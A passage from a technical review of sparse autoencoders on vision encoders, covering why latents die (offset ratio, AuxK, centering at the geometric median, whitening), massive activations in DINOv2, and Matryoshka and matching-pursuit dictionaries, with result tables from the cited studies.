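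For example, suppose all tokens point in nearly the same direction, but 90% have length 10 and 10% have length 100. The average length is 19 and the standard deviation is 27, so $\gamma$ is only about 0.7, which looks harmless. Scaling every token to the same length leaves only the small differences in direction. If these differences are a tenth of the token's length, $\gamma$ is about 10, and most latents in a TopK SAE start dead.

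This happens in real encoders such as DINOv3 7B, where normalizing each token before the measurement raised $\gamma$ by a median factor of 5.3, and by 16.9 in one layer. In ESM3, whose tokens have similar lengths, the median factor was 1.1. Without the normalization, $\gamma$ and death had a correlation of −0.61 across DINOv3 7B's layers, so the layers with the most dead latents appeared safest. Simon and colleagues normalized the tokens only for the measurement and trained their SAEs on the original activations.

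### Why training repairs so little

The bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ can learn the average activation and remove the shift, so training for long enough should revive the latents. Simon and colleagues tracked this process on artificial activations and found that the two kinds of dead latent recover at very different speeds.

Latents that were positive but outcompeted revived within about 200,000 steps at $\gamma = 20$. The winning latents first learn to represent the average activation and later shrink, which lowers the value the others must exceed to become active. Latents that are always negative receive no gradient of their own and can recover only if the bias changes. None of them revived when the bias was frozen.

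The bias learns slowly for two reasons. An encoder weight's gradient is multiplied by the input, so it grows with the offset, while the bias's gradient does not. The weights therefore capture the average activation first, which leaves little error to move the bias toward it. At $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to the average within 200,000 steps. At $\gamma$ of about 20, it had covered 90% after 2 million steps, and at 30 or more, only 50% to 70%.

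Recovery can also kill latents. As the winners shrink, some fall below zero and become permanently negative. In layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of outcompeted latents fell by 79 percentage points, but the share of permanently negative ones rose by 76, so the total share of dead latents barely fell. The bias in that layer had learned less than 0.3% of the average activation after 100,000 steps, the length of Pach and colleagues' CLS runs. The offset's absolute length matters here as well as $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both had a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% dead latents. AlphaFold3's average activation was 160 times longer than ESM3's, and after the same amount of training it still had 98% dead latents, compared with 83% for ESM3.

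### Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK

Older remedies try to revive dead latents. Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used, periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. This can rescue a latent stuck in a useless direction, but it does not remove the offset, so the new direction still has to compete with latents that the offset favours. Simon and colleagues did not test resampling separately.

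Ghost gradients keep the dead latents' weights but supply an artificial training signal. The method computes what the dead latents would reconstruct if their activations were the exponentials of their pre-activations, and sends gradients back through that reconstruction. An exponential is never zero, so every dead latent gets some signal, but for a pre-activation of −10 the exponential is only 0.000045. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why ghost gradients did little for latents whose pre-activations an offset had pushed far below zero. Ghost gradients helped somewhat with latents that died later from a strong L1 penalty.

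AuxK is the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced for TopK SAEs. It works as follows:

1. Mark a latent as dead when it has not been active for a set number of tokens.
2. Compute the error that the living latents leave, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Reconstruct this error from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to get $\hat{e}$.
4. Add $\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$ to the training loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

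This way, the dead latents learn something the rest of the dictionary has missed, at about 10% more computation. In language models, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without any countermeasure. They attributed most of the improvement to AuxK together with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.

On high-$\gamma$ activations, AuxK reaches only some of the dead latents. The loss applies ReLU before reconstructing the error, so a latent with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing and gets no gradient. AuxK also doesn't make the bias learn faster. But it stabilizes outcompeted latents while the bar is falling, so fewer of them drop below zero. On artificial data, this prevented nearly all such new deaths up to a $\gamma$ of about 20. From about 25 the bar fell too steeply, and at 30 almost every revival came with a new death, though most of the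 dead latents at that $\gamma$ had been negative from the start. On the real models, AuxK left at least 75% of latents dead in the worst cases.

AuxK's good results on language models are also partly due to the rest of the recipe. Gao and colleagues started the SAE's bias at the geometric median of a sample of activations, which removes most of the offset before training. Someone who uses AuxK on a vision encoder but starts the bias at zero leaves out the step that may matter more there. Gao and colleagues also subtracted from each vector the average of its own entries, but this removes only one number per vector and leaves most of the offset in place when different dimensions have different averages.

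### Mean-centering

Mean-centering removes the shift. If $b_{\text{pre}}$ starts at the average activation $\mu$, the pre-activation becomes $w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$, and no latent starts with an advantage or disadvantage that applies to every input. This requires computing the mean once before training and adds no computation afterwards.

The average needs care in vision models, because a few very long tokens can distort it. In the earlier example, the arithmetic mean lies at 19 along the shared direction while 90% of tokens lie at 10. Subtracting it would leave those tokens at −9, with a new offset in the opposite direction. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, lies at 10. Simon and colleagues calculated it from 500 tokens per model. For 15 of their 19 models it was close to the mean, but both DINOv3 models were among the four exceptions:

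| Model and layer | Dead without centering | Centered at the mean | Centered at the geometric median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 Base, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3 7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |

The two methods differed most at these layers, so the typical difference is smaller. The geometric median is still the safer default for any encoder with high-norm tokens.

Centering also changed what the latents represented. In synthetic data built from known directions, the average similarity between each true direction and its closest atom was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without. For DINOv3, Simon and colleagues used CLIP as the independent encoder to score monosemanticity. Most of the 8,192 latents in the centered SAE scored above zero, while almost none in the uncentered one had a meaningful score. Dead latents have no images to score, so much of this gain may come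 from having more living latents. The comparison doesn't establish that living latents are clearer in a centered SAE than in an uncentered one. Centering can also change how similar separately trained dictionaries appear.

Latents can still die from other causes. A centered ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 started with no dead latents, but about 80% died during training with an L1 weight of 0.1. The Adam optimizer can also kill rarely active latents. It keeps running averages of past gradients for each weight, and when a latent becomes active after a long inactive period, these outdated averages can cause an oversized update that switches it off again. SparseAdam avoids this by updating the averages only when a latent has a gradient. Simon and colleagues mention it as a possible addition but did not test it.

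### Whitening for layers with few directions

In the first layer of DINOv3 7B, 23.5% of latents were still dead after centering because the variance was concentrated in a few directions. Latents aligned with those directions have large pre-activations, so TopK selects them every time and the other latents never activate.

Effective rank measures this concentration. If $p_j$ is the share of variance along the $j$-th principal component (the principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them), then

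$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

Ten directions with equal variance give a value of 10, while two directions that hold 99% and 1% of the variance give 1.06. For DINOv3 7B's first layer, the value is about five, or 0.12% of the 4,096 dimensions.

PCA whitening projects the centered activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so every direction has equal variance. It eliminated the remaining dead latents in every layer where Simon and colleagues tried it. Scaling each original dimension to a standard deviation of 1 is less effective, because the dimensions stay correlated. In Evo1, a genomic model, this scaling reduced dead latents only from 73% to 49%.

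Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimension. Their results suggest treating this threshold as a warning rather than a rule. In three of the eight layers they list below 2%, including those of DINOv2 Large and Stable Diffusion 3.5, centering alone left no more than 2.3% of latents dead.

The drawback of whitening is that a direction with a thousandth of another's variance counts equally in the loss, even if it is mostly noise. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that whitening in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B reduced the error outside the single strongest direction by 39.4% but multiplied the total error by 2.4. The paper did not test whitening on an image encoder. Partial whitening is a compromise that replaces each variance $\lambda_j$ with $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 0$ changes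 nothing and $\alpha = 1$ whitens fully. In Evo1, an $\alpha$ of about 0.6 was enough to eliminate the dead latents.

### Massive activations in DINOv2

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few dimensions of a few tokens. The offset that kills latents is present in every token and raises the average, whereas massive activations mainly raise the variance. Normalizing each token also hides them, so $\gamma$ does not detect them. They can spoil a dictionary's scores even when every latent is alive.

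Delisle and Tan studied them in the Base version of DINOv2, using patch tokens from layer 8. The longest token was 57 times as long as the median one, and the first principal component (PC1) held 96.2% of the variance. Reconstructing that one direction well is enough for an excellent score. Their BatchTopK SAEs, with 6,144 latents and an L0 of 32, left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34.3% of the variance outside PC1. If the error along PC1 is negligible, the ratio between these figures follows from PC1's share $w_1$:

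$$\frac{\text{unexplained outside PC1}}{\text{unexplained in total}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.962} \approx 26$$

The paper tests two ways to separate PC1 from the rest. The first, a bypass coefficient, removes each activation's component along PC1 before the SAE and adds it back to the SAE's reconstruction of the remainder. As a control, the paper applies the same bypass to a random direction. The second uses registers, either in a DINOv2 model trained with them or by adding a register to the ordinary model and redirecting the output of selected neurons into it.

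| Condition | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Latents matched between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SAE | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| Random direction bypassed | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.4% | 28.5% |
| PC1 bypassed | 96.2% | 1.3% | 33.3% | 16.6% |
| Added register, 2 neurons | 75.7% | 8.5% | 34.9% | 25.3% |
| Added register, 50 neurons | 4.0% | 41.5% | 42.9% | 13.8% |
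| Model trained with registers | 4.0% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 15.9% |

The bypass improved reconstruction outside PC1 by only about 3%, compared with 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It also lowered the share of latents with a close match in another run (a cosine similarity above 0.7). However, the median latent's similarity to its best match rose slightly with the bypass, from 0.40 to 0.42, so some of the ordinary SAE's close matches may have come from atoms that leaned towards PC1 in both runs.

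Registers nearly closed the gap between the two error measures. R2 fell from 98.7% to 57.2% in the model trained with registers, but the earlier score came mostly from a few very long tokens, so the drop doesn't mean that the dictionary became worse. The errors outside PC1 are not strictly comparable either, because the models' activations differ and each calculation leaves out a different direction.

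All 6,144 latents stayed alive in every condition. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean before training, so this result is consistent with Simon and colleagues' account. But the experiments were very small. The training set had 512 images from CIFAR-100, another collection of 32-pixel photographs, and the test set had 128. The training images yielded 131,072 patches, and the SAE was trained on each about 312 times. The large gap between the two error measures follows from the activations themselves and should persist in a larger sample if PC1 remains as dominant. The small gain from the bypass and the match rates are less certain, because an SAE trained on so few images can learn details peculiar to them. Repeating the training with three random seeds doesn't address this problem, since all three runs used the same images.

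*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* sets a 15% limit on unexplained variance, which the ordinary DINOv2 SAE here would easily meet. That study's DINOv2 has registers, so the two error measures are probably close there. On an encoder with massive activations, however, meeting the same limit would be weak evidence that the SAE reconstructs most of the content well.

A simpler option is to remove long tokens from the training set. Delisle and Tan tested this on language models by dropping vectors more than ten times as long as the median. In GPT-2, the SAE then reconstructed ordinary tokens slightly better than before, but its squared error on all tokens was 3.5 times the total variance, worse than always predicting the average. Such an SAE is usable only if long tokens bypass it or a separate SAE handles them.

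### A check to run before training

A single batch of activations can reveal these problems before any training. The checks take little time compared with a training run:

1. Collect about 100,000 vectors from the planned layer and hook point, with the planned mix of tokens. Simon and colleagues found that measured death rates level off at about this number. Four patches from each of 25,000 images are better than every patch from 500.
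2. Compare the longest vector with the median one, and calculate PC1's share of the variance. A length ratio of 57 and a share of 96%, as in DINOv2 Base, mean that R2 will be misleading. In that case, report the error outside PC1 too, or use a version of the encoder with registers.
3. Scale a copy of each vector to the same length, then calculate $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ from the copies. The two formulas predict the initial death rates for the planned $k$ and dictionary size.
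4. Calculate the mean and the geometric median of the vectors in the form the SAE will receive. If the two differ clearly in length or direction, long tokens are distorting the mean. Start $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the geometric median in either case.
5. Calculate the effective rank from the scaled copies. For a 768-dimensional encoder, the 2% warning level is about 15 directions.
6. Create the SAE with its planned settings but don't train it. Run the batch through it with $b_{\text{pre}}$ at zero and again at the geometric median, and count the latents that are never active.

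The last step is the most reliable because it counts dead latents directly, without assuming normal distributions. If fewer than 5% are dead after centering, the threshold Simon and colleagues use, centering is enough. If more are dead and the effective rank is low, partial whitening is worth trying, followed by another count. AuxK is still worth adding for latents that die later. If the count starts near zero and rises during training, the likely causes are the learning rate, the sparsity penalty or the optimizer, and further changes to the centering will not help.

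## Matryoshka and other hierarchical dictionaries

A larger dictionary has room for narrow concepts, but the narrow latents can displace the broad ones. Suppose a small dictionary has a single latent for dogs. In a dictionary ten times the size, training may produce separate latents for spaniels, terriers and Dalmatians and leave none for dogs in general. Researchers call this splitting. Absorption is a less visible failure. The dog latent remains but no longer activates on Dalmatians, because the Dalmatian latent's atom now also contains the dog direction. A search with the dog latent would miss every Dalmatian, even though the latent's top images would all still show dogs.

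Matryoshka SAEs use a loss that requires part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest. Matching pursuit SAEs instead change the encoder so that it selects latents one at a time.

### Why sparsity encourages absorption

Let the first of two coordinates stand for "dog" and the second for a Dalmatian's spots. After centering, an ordinary dog has the activation (3, 0) and a Dalmatian has (3, 2). Two different dictionaries can reconstruct both perfectly:

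| | Separate concepts | Absorbed concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atom 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Atom 2 | (0, 1) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| Latents active on a Dalmatian | 1 and 2 | 2 only |
| Sum of latent values on a Dalmatian | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Squared error with both latents available | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error with only latent 1 available | 4 | 13 |

In the absorbed dictionary, latent 1 can have encoder weights (1, −2), which give 3 for an ordinary dog and −1 for a Dalmatian. Every common sparsity rule favours this dictionary. The L1 penalty is lower because the latent values have a smaller sum, and TopK leaves a slot free for another latent.

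In the last row of the table, the loss also includes the error that remains when only latent 1 is available. This reverses the ranking, with a total of 4 for the separate dictionary and 13 for the absorbed one. The separate dictionary still has the lower total, 8 against 13, if TopK allows only one active latent.

Chanin and colleagues had described absorption in language models. Zaigrajew and colleagues mention it as one possible reason why the atoms of their CLIP dictionaries are not fully perpendicular, but they did not measure how often it occurs.

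### Nesting by position in the dictionary

The first Matryoshka design gives the latents a fixed order and requires the first $m$ of them to reconstruct the input on their own, for several values of $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \big\| x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \big\|_2^2, \qquad \hat{x}_{1:m} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{1:m} + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $z_{1:m}$ keeps the first $m$ latent values and sets the rest to zero, and $M$ is the list of subset sizes. Wittenmayer and colleagues use this form. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* sums the lengths of the errors without squaring them. Both versions give every subset the same weight.

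Pach and colleagues set the subsets at 6.25%, 18.75%, 43.75% and 100% of the dictionary. With 4,096 latents, this gives:

| Subset | Latents in the subset | Latents added | Loss terms that include the added latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 4 |
| 2 | 768 | 512 | 3 |
| 3 | 1,792 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 2,304 | 1 |

The first 256 latents become general because they have to approximate every image without the later latents. One latent for each of ImageNet's 120 or so dog breeds would use up almost half of this first subset and help reconstruct only 12% of the images. A single dog latent covers all the breeds and leaves 255 latents for everything else. Later latents can represent what the first ones leave out, such as the difference between a Dalmatian and an average dog.

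The sparsity rule also pushes the early latents toward broader concepts. BatchTopK selects an average of 20 latents per image from the whole dictionary before the loss divides it into subsets. If the active latents were spread evenly, only 1.25 of the 20 would fall among the first 256, and the reconstruction from that first subset would be poor. Training can reduce this error by making the early latents active on more images, which requires them to represent broader concepts.

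The loss protects a broad latent only from absorption by latents in later groups. If the latents for "dog" and "Dalmatian" are both among the last 2,304, they appear in the same loss term, and the loss encourages absorption as much as it would in a flat dictionary. The subset sizes therefore determine which pairs of concepts the loss can protect from absorption. The formula also doesn't require a later latent to have a parent.

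Wittenmayer and colleagues used this design for their CC12M dictionary of 8,192 latents, with BatchTopK keeping an average of 12 active per patch. They also tried dictionaries of about 4,000 and 16,000 latents. As dictionary size increased, average segmentation overlap hardly changed (41.1%, 41.3% and 40.8%), classification accuracy rose, and the C² score, their DINOv2-based measure of consistency, fell.

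### Nesting by the number of active latents

Zaigrajew and colleagues use the same name for a different design. Their SAE applies TopK several times to the same pre-activations, with a larger $k$ each time, and adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i \big\| x - \hat{x}_{(k_i)} \big\|_2^2$$

The reconstruction $\hat{x}_{(k_i)}$ uses the $k_i$ strongest latents of that particular image. In the main experiments, $k$ starts at 64 and doubles from level to level, up to the full dictionary of 6,144 latents. Uniform weighting sets every $\alpha_i$ to 1. Reverse weighting sets $\alpha_i = h - i + 1$, so with seven levels the weights run from 7 for the smallest $k$ down to 1 for the largest. The sparsest level then has 25% of the total weight instead of 14%. (The paper lists seven reverse weights but eight uniform ones, so anyone reproducing the recipe should check the number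 of levels in the code.)

In this design, no latent is fixed to a coarse or fine level. A latent can be among the 64 strongest on one photograph and rank 500th on the next. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the low levels as coarse concepts and the high levels as fine ones, but the loss only requires the strongest latents of each image to approximate it well. A specific Dalmatian latent can be among the strongest on a photograph of a Dalmatian. Merging "dog" and "Dalmatian" into one latent frees a place at the sparsest level, so the incentive for absorption remains. The design does remove TopK's dependence on a single $k$.

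Two designs share the name Matryoshka SAE, which can cause confusion. Wittenmayer and colleagues credit Zaigrajew and colleagues with the Matryoshka SAE but give the position-based loss. A user who wants to cut off the dictionary after its first few hundred latents needs an SAE trained by position, while one who wants to vary the number of active latents per image needs the other design.

### Results on CLIP embeddings

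Zaigrajew and colleagues compared their SAE with ReLU and TopK versions on the 768-dimensional final embedding of CLIP's Large model. All the SAEs in the table have 6,144 latents. The table's second column, which is not in the paper, converts the reported share of zeros into a count. Neighbour agreement is the CKNNA score, which compares the similarities between images in the original embeddings with those in the latent values, using only pairs that are among each other's ten nearest neighbours in both.

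| SAE | Active latents implied by the share of zeros | Share of zeros | Variance unexplained | Same ImageNet prediction | Neighbour agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 2,160 | 64.9% | 0.4% | 99.4% | 0.781 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 2,750 | 55.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.822 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 310 | 95.0% | 17.2% | 93.0% | 0.762 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 610 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 98.7% | 0.874 |
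| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 1,050 | 82.9% | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.809 |
| Matryoshka, uniform weighting | 1,550 | 74.8% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.848 |

The cosine similarity between input and reconstruction was 0.997 with reverse weighting and 0.999 with uniform. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that the Matryoshka SAEs combine sparsity and reconstruction better than the available alternatives. They are sparser than the ReLU SAEs at a similar error, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The sparsity in the TopK rows is inconsistent with the listed settings, since 64 active latents out of 6,144 would leave 99.0% at zero, not 95.0%. More importantly, both Matryoshka SAEs use more active latents than the embedding has dimensions, so an error below 1% is not impressive.

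Measuring sparsity as the share of zeros also hides an increase in the number of active latents. When the dictionary doubled to 12,288 latents, the share of zeros under reverse weighting rose from 82.9% to 88.4%, but the number of active latents per image rose from about 1,050 to about 1,430.

The design's main advantage appeared when Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only the strongest latents at test time and gradually added more. TopK SAEs trained with $k$ = 32 or 64 stopped improving soon after the number of latents reached $k$. The Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than the $k$ = 32 SAE with the fewest latents, but they quickly overtook it and kept improving. A single Matryoshka SAE can therefore serve users who want different levels of detail.

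The Matryoshka SAE did not produce more latents with a clear name than a TopK SAE. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared each atom with CLIP's embeddings of common caption words. They named a latent after its best-matching word if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.42 and was at least twice that of the second-best word. By this test, the Matryoshka SAE had 140 named latents with reverse weighting and 125 with uniform weighting, compared with 238 for TopK with $k$ = 64 and 29 for ReLU with λ = 0.003. Single words miss many visual concepts, so these totals are probably far too low, but their order suggests that a sparser SAE yields more nameable latents than a nested one.

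### BatchTopK with and without nesting

Pach and colleagues isolate the effect of nesting better, because both of their SAEs use BatchTopK with $k$ = 20 and differ only in the loss. The results below are for CLS tokens at layer 22 of CLIP's Large model. Each cell gives the flat SAE first and the Matryoshka SAE second.

| Expansion factor | Best monosemanticity | Average monosemanticity | R2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
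| 1 | 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 68.7% / 65.5% |
| 4 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 74.9% / 71.5% |
| 16 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 76.8% / 75.4% |
| 64 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 77.4% / 76.6% |

Nesting raised the best latent's score considerably in small dictionaries, but the average rose by only 0.01 to 0.03, and the standard deviation across latents was 0.12 to 0.19. At layer 23 with a factor of 64, nesting lowered the average from 0.17 to 0.12. For the last layer of SigLIP, with CLIP as the encoder used for scoring, the two designs scored within 0.01 of each other up to a factor of 8, and the nested one scored 0.02 lower at 16 and 64. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs have clearer latents therefore comes mainly from small CLIP dictionaries.

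The loss in R2 also depended on dictionary size, falling from about three percentage points in small dictionaries to less than one at a factor of 64. At layer 11, the nested SAE even reconstructed slightly better in the two largest dictionaries (75.2% against 74.7%, and 74.5% against 73.5%).

The monosemanticity score may also be the wrong measure for a hierarchical dictionary, because it is higher for latents whose images closely resemble one another. A latent for "animal" scores lower than one for "koala" even if both are perfectly accurate, so keeping broad latents can lower an SAE's score.

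### Matching pursuit: encoding what is left

Matching pursuit is an algorithm from 1993 that builds up an approximation one atom at a time. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) turned it into an SAE, called MP-SAE. Its encoder has no weights of its own and uses the dictionary directly:

1. Subtract the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the input to get the first remainder, or residual.
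2. Compute the dot product of the residual with every atom and pick the atom with the largest value.
3. Record that value as the latent's value, and subtract the value times the atom from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the new residual for a fixed number of steps.

The five-atom example from the background section shows the difference from TopK. The centred input is (1, 2, 3), and the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0).

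| Step | Residual before the step | Atom picked | Value | Squared error after the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3.0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | (1, 2, 0) | 4 | 2.2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | (−0.32, 0.24, 0) | 2 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The first two steps match TopK with $k$ = 2. At the third step, an untrained TopK SAE would add atom 2 with its original value of 2.0. Atom 4 has already covered most of that part of the input, so the squared error would rise from 0.16 to 3.2. Matching pursuit adds only the missing 0.24. Training a TopK SAE reduces this double counting, but the encoder still has to compute all the latent values at once.

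If every atom has length 1, the residual after each step is perpendicular to the atom just picked. The squared error then falls by exactly the square of the latent's value:

$$\|r^{(t)}\|^2 = \|r^{(t-1)}\|^2 - \big(z^{(t)}\big)^2$$

In the example, 14 − 9 = 5 and 5 − 4.84 = 0.16. More steps never increase the error, so a user can change the number of steps after training. With enough steps, the reconstruction approaches the best the dictionary allows.

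### Concepts that depend on earlier ones

The order of selection matters only when atoms overlap. If the atoms are perpendicular, subtracting one doesn't change the dot products with the others, and matching pursuit picks the same latents as TopK. But related concepts are unlikely to have perpendicular atoms. If the atoms for two spaniel breeds have a cosine similarity of 0.9, a picture of one breed also gives the other breed's latent a high pre-activation. After matching pursuit subtracts the correct atom, the other atom's dot product with the residual is close to zero.

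*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) calls the resulting structure conditional orthogonality. Concepts at different levels, such as "dog" and a particular coat pattern, should interfere little with each other, while concepts at the same level may overlap. Because each choice depends on what the earlier atoms left unexplained, the encoder can also extract concepts that a single linear map followed by a threshold cannot separate. The residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the latest atom. After step 3 in the example, the residual (−0.32, 0, 0) is no longer perpendicular to atom 4. A related method, orthogonal matching pursuit, makes the residual perpendicular to all the atoms chosen so far at every step, but *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that the residuals of the simpler method are often nearly perpendicular to the earlier atoms too.

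Costa and colleagues trained MP-SAE on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 1,000 atoms and ten steps. It usually picked atoms resembling whole digits first and then added pen strokes. For a zero with an extra stroke inside it, two atoms were enough to recover the overall shape. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs assembled the same digit from many strokes.

MP-SAE and ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were also trained on the final layer of SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT trained on class labels, using the CLS and patch tokens of ImageNet images. Training took 50 passes with an expansion factor of 25. MP-SAE had a higher R2 than the other SAEs at similar sparsity on all four encoders. On DINOv2, MP-SAE's error continued to fall as more latents were activated at test time, whereas TopK SAEs often became worse.

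These results show better reconstruction, but not that the first atoms picked on a photograph are broad concepts such as "animal". The digit experiment cannot establish that either, because it used raw images, in which a coarse shape is easy to recognize. Costa and colleagues measured the overlap between atoms with the Babel function, which is the largest total similarity between one atom and any $r$ others. On MNIST, MP-SAE's dictionary had more overlap than those of most other SAEs, but the atoms it used together had less. For the image encoders, the figure's caption reports the same pattern, but the accompanying text reports the opposite, so the vision result is unclear.

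### Do the latents match a known tree?

Pach and colleagues compared the hierarchy in a Matryoshka SAE with biological taxonomy. They trained the SAE on CLIP embeddings of iNaturalist, a dataset of plant, animal and fungus photographs, and based the subset sizes on the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most and measured the depth of the lowest taxonomic category shared by each pair. A depth of 2 means that two images share a phylum but not a class, and larger numbers mean closer relatives.

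| Group | Latents added | Average depth | Average monosemanticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (kingdoms) | 3 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 2 (phyla) | 13 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 (classes) | 53 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 4 (orders) | 290 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 5 (families) | 1,177 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Pach and colleagues read this as a sign that the two hierarchies can align. The overall trend weakly supports this reading. Average depth falls between the first two groups and barely changes between the third and the fourth. If the groups matched the taxonomy, the average would rise from about 1 to about 5, but it ranges only from 2.92 to 4.06. The first group's average also comes from only three latents.

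Judging latents by their 16 strongest images may understate how much they differ in breadth. Those images can all show the same kind of organism even when the latent is broad, so a latent active on all plants might look like a latent for orchids. Sampling images from the whole range of activation would show each latent's breadth more accurately. The experiment also has no flat dictionary for comparison. Sorting the latents of an ordinary SAE from most to least frequent might produce the same trend, since a latent active on many images tends to be less specific.

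Flat dictionaries do contain broad latents. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary ReLU SAE with 12,288 latents on the CLS token at each of the 40 layers of a DINOv2 model. ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to a tree of word meanings, in which a Pembroke corgi is a corgi and a corgi is a dog. For each latent, Olson and colleagues found the smallest category that includes all the classes on which it is active, and calculated

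$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes on which the latent is active}}{\text{ImageNet classes in that category}}$$

At layer 24, most latents were active either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. One was active on seven kinds of bird, with a coverage of 0.119, which implies a category of about 59 classes. At layer 36, 90 latents were active on more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1, including latents for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays together. The paper states in its discussion section that early layers match the tree better, but its results show the opposite.

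Ninety latents are only 0.7% of the dictionary, and some of the categories are very small. Grey whales and orcas are the only whales in ImageNet, so a latent active on those two classes gets full coverage. The measure is also very strict about unrelated classes. A latent active on every dog breed and one class of furniture would have very low coverage, because the smallest category containing both is huge. Olson and colleagues do not state how many images of a class must activate a latent for the class to count.

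In the study, some broad categories appeared in a dictionary trained without a nested loss, so finding a whale latent in a Matryoshka SAE does not show that nesting produced it. A proper test would be to train flat and nested SAEs with the same images, size and L0, and compare the coverage of their latents. Counting how often a dog latent is inactive on images labelled as dogs would also measure absorption directly.

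### Finding parents from joint activity

Neither test examines whether a broad latent is active whenever its narrower relatives are. Wittenmayer and colleagues looked for such pairs in their patch dictionary. For a possible parent $u$ and child $v$, they calculated

$$C_{uv} = \frac{\text{activation of } v \text{ on patches where } u \text{ and } v \text{ are both active}}{\text{activation of } v \text{ on all patches}}$$

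and recorded a link if $C_{uv}$ exceeded a threshold. For example, if a Dalmatian latent has the values 5, 3, 1 and 1 on four patches and the dog latent is active on the first two, the score is 8/10. Working with patches avoids many accidental links. Cows often appear in photographs of fields, but a patch on the cow's side usually contains no field.

People rated 990 of the linked pairs on a five-point scale and judged most of them mostly or fully related. A language model was shown the top images and active regions of pairs that people had found consistent and related. Its answers matched the direction of the link in 79.79% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. These links are the best available evidence that a nested vision dictionary contains usable parent–child relations. They are also evidence against complete absorption in those pairs, because a parent that did not activate on its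 child's patches would have a score near zero.

The links do not always represent a hierarchy. A latent active on 90% of all patches would score about 0.9 with almost every other latent, even unrelated ones, so the threshold should account for the parent's overall frequency. Some links also connect an object to its parts, such as a turtle and its shell. The raters judged only links from the nested dictionary, so it is unknown how many good pairs the same calculation would find in a flat dictionary.

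The links also affect how latents are named. Comparing an atom with CLIP's text embeddings worked well for the first group but failed for later ones. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore added the SAE's bias and the atoms of a latent's parents to the latent's own atom before looking for the closest word. This fits the idea that later atoms represent differences from a broader concept. For example, a Dalmatian atom that contains only the spots is not close to the word "Dalmatian" until the dog atom is added. Naming tools designed for flat dictionaries can therefore mislabel the fine latents of a nested one.

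### Training and encoding costs

Nesting by the number of active latents adds work to every training step because the decoder produces one reconstruction per level. With seven levels, a simple implementation runs the encoder once and the decoder seven times, for a total of eight matrix multiplications, compared with two for a flat SAE. Zaigrajew and colleagues list this overhead as a limitation and suggest specialized code that processes the levels in parallel. Using the trained SAE takes no extra computation. Nesting by position needs less computation in principle, since each group's contribution can be computed once and added to the sum of the earlier groups.

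Larger dictionaries also had more dead latents. When the dictionary grew from 6,144 to 12,288 latents, the number that were dead on the training images rose from 22 to 491 under uniform weighting and from 4 to 124 under reverse weighting. Zaigrajew and colleagues reduced these numbers with soft-capping, which replaces each latent value $z$ with $s\tanh(z/s)$ so that no value can exceed a chosen limit $s$. In the larger dictionary, it left 172 dead latents under uniform weighting and 66 under reverse weighting. The share of variance unexplained rose slightly, from 0.5% to 0.7% under reverse weighting.

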